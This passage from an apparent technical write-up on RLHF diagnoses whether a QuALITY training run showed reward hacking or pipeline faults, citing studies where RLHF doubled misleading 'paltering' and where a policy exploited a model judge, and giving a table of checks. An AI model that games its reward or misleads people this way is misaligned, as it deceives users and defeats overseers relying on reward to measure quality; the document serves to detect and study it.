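The dispute is mainly about what caused this result. Chandna and colleagues accept that RLHF can make models mislead people, and other evidence supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the decisions people made after consulting an AI assistant in a simulated marketplace. After RLHF, the harm from paltering (misleading someone with selective truths) nearly doubled, but vague wording became less misleading.

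Reward hacking does not require a truncated query either. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge saw the whole question, yet reward kept rising after accuracy on new problems had peaked at about 73% and begun to fall. This is a cleaner demonstration than the QuALITY runs, but because the judge was a model, it does not show that people would have been fooled.

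### Tests in order of cost

Reading a few of the model's actual inputs would have exposed the QuALITY faults before any training. The table lists the checks from least to most effort. The first two take minutes, the next two need only a trained reward model, and the last three need checkpoints of the policy.

| | Symptom | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers invent details, or accuracy stays near chance | The policy or reward model receives only part of the query | Turn the input tokens back into text and read them |
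| 2 | KL divergence stays at 0 and reward hardly moves | A frozen adapter, or rounding that discards updates | Compare the weights before and after several updates |
| 3 | Reward swings between batches without a trend | Query offsets in the update | Compute the mean and spread of raw scores for each query template |
| 4 | The reward model ranks pairs well but rewards trivial details | Too much overlap within pairs | Compare score gaps and accuracy at different degrees of overlap |
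| 5 | Preference loss falls while answers get worse | Likelihood displacement | Track the log-probability of preferred texts, then read new answers |
| 6 | Nearly all answers share a layout or a letter | A format cue, or a policy that ignores content | Reformat the query or swap the options, and compare the answers |
| 7 | Reward rises but users notice no improvement | Reward hacking | Compare reward with a measure of quality not used in training |

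For test 1, a team can add a marker to the end of every query and count how many markers remain, as Chandna and colleagues did for the programming problems. The reward model needs the same check because its input often comes from separate code. The team can also score some answers twice, once with the right story and once with an unrelated one. If the scores don't change, the reward model is not using the story.

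Test 2 should cover the copy of the weights that generates answers, since a 16-bit copy may not change after a single update. A reward change of exactly zero, as in the frozen-adapter run by Haque and colleagues, is another warning sign, because a run that was updating the weights, even ineffectively, would nearly always show some small change.

In *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives rough ranges for the usual training metrics. KL divergence should climb gradually to between 2 and 5, and PPO should clip 5% to 30% of tokens. A clip rate of 0 can mean that the code compares the policy with itself, but it is normal in a pipeline that takes only one step per batch.

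Some faults on Lambert's list change the weights and so pass test 2. For example, the loss may include the query's tokens, or the code may attach the reward to the end of a padded row instead of the answer's last token. Printing one answer token by token, with the loss mask and reward beside each token, exposes both faults.

Test 3 has no universal threshold in points, because the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.1 across the fifteen supervised models that Haque and colleagues scored. The spread among several answers to one query is a better reference. For example, if that spread is 0.5 and the average scores for poems and articles differ by 4, query offsets dominate the raw scores, and the pipeline needs a baseline for each query.

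Two results in test 4 should cause concern. Accuracy near 50% on the closest pairs means the reward model has learned little from them. Near-perfect accuracy with very large score gaps suggests the model is using a shortcut, such as penalizing texts with missing endings. To test for this, a team can cut both texts off mid-sentence and score them again. If the gap disappears, the reward model was probably scoring completeness.

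A fall in test 5 can be harmless, so the team should read new answers before acting on it.

Swapping the options in test 6 can reveal a position bias that isn't visible from accuracy alone. If the correct answer is equally often A and B, a policy that always answers B scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. A policy that follows the content changes its letter after a swap, while one that answers B 98% of the time regardless of content keeps its letter on at least 96% of questions.

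Test 7 needs enough answers to detect the expected change. With 200 questions per checkpoint and accuracy near 50%, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 5 points if each checkpoint is given different questions. This sample is large enough to detect a rise from 49% to 72%, but detecting a fall from 52% to 50% would take about 5,000 questions per checkpoint.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. If 75% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 75% of the time. Kenton and colleagues instead track the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. In their run without a debating opponent, the coefficient fell steadily as the policy learned to exploit the judge.

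### Diagnosing the QuALITY run

Suppose a team has finished the original story run. Reward has risen, accuracy has fallen from 52% to 50%, and the answers sound more persuasive. These results match the last row of the table, but they aren't enough to conclude that reward hacking occurred.

Starting from the first row leads to a different conclusion. The end-of-query markers are missing from nearly all of the policy's stories, and the reward model's input has no story at all. The weights have clearly changed, so test 2 passes. The queries share one template and the run did not use DPO, so tests 3 and 5 add little. Test 4 needs preference pairs scored with the story included, so it can't be run until the reward model's input is repaired.

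When the team swaps the options, the policy still picks the same letter. The team then repeats test 6 on the supervised checkpoint and finds that it already prefers B. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthened an existing bias in the runs that ended at B, so the team should fix the supervised stage as well.

The next step is to restore the missing information while changing as little else as possible. Training on full stories takes a lot of compute and requires a different model. A less compute-intensive option is to keep Llama 2, give it the opening of each story, and train only on questions that the opening can answer. GPT-4o's estimate is that about 970 of the 8,525 training queries meet this condition. The reward model would be retrained on inputs that include the opening, then given the same opening as Llama 2.

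If accuracy now rises along with reward, missing context was probably the main cause of the original result. If only reward rises, the policy is exploiting a reward model that was given the evidence, and Wen's explanation becomes much more plausible. The 970 remaining questions may be unusually easy and are few for PPO, so the team should run several seeds and also run the old setup on the same questions for comparison. It would then need human evaluators to test whether the answers also mislead people.
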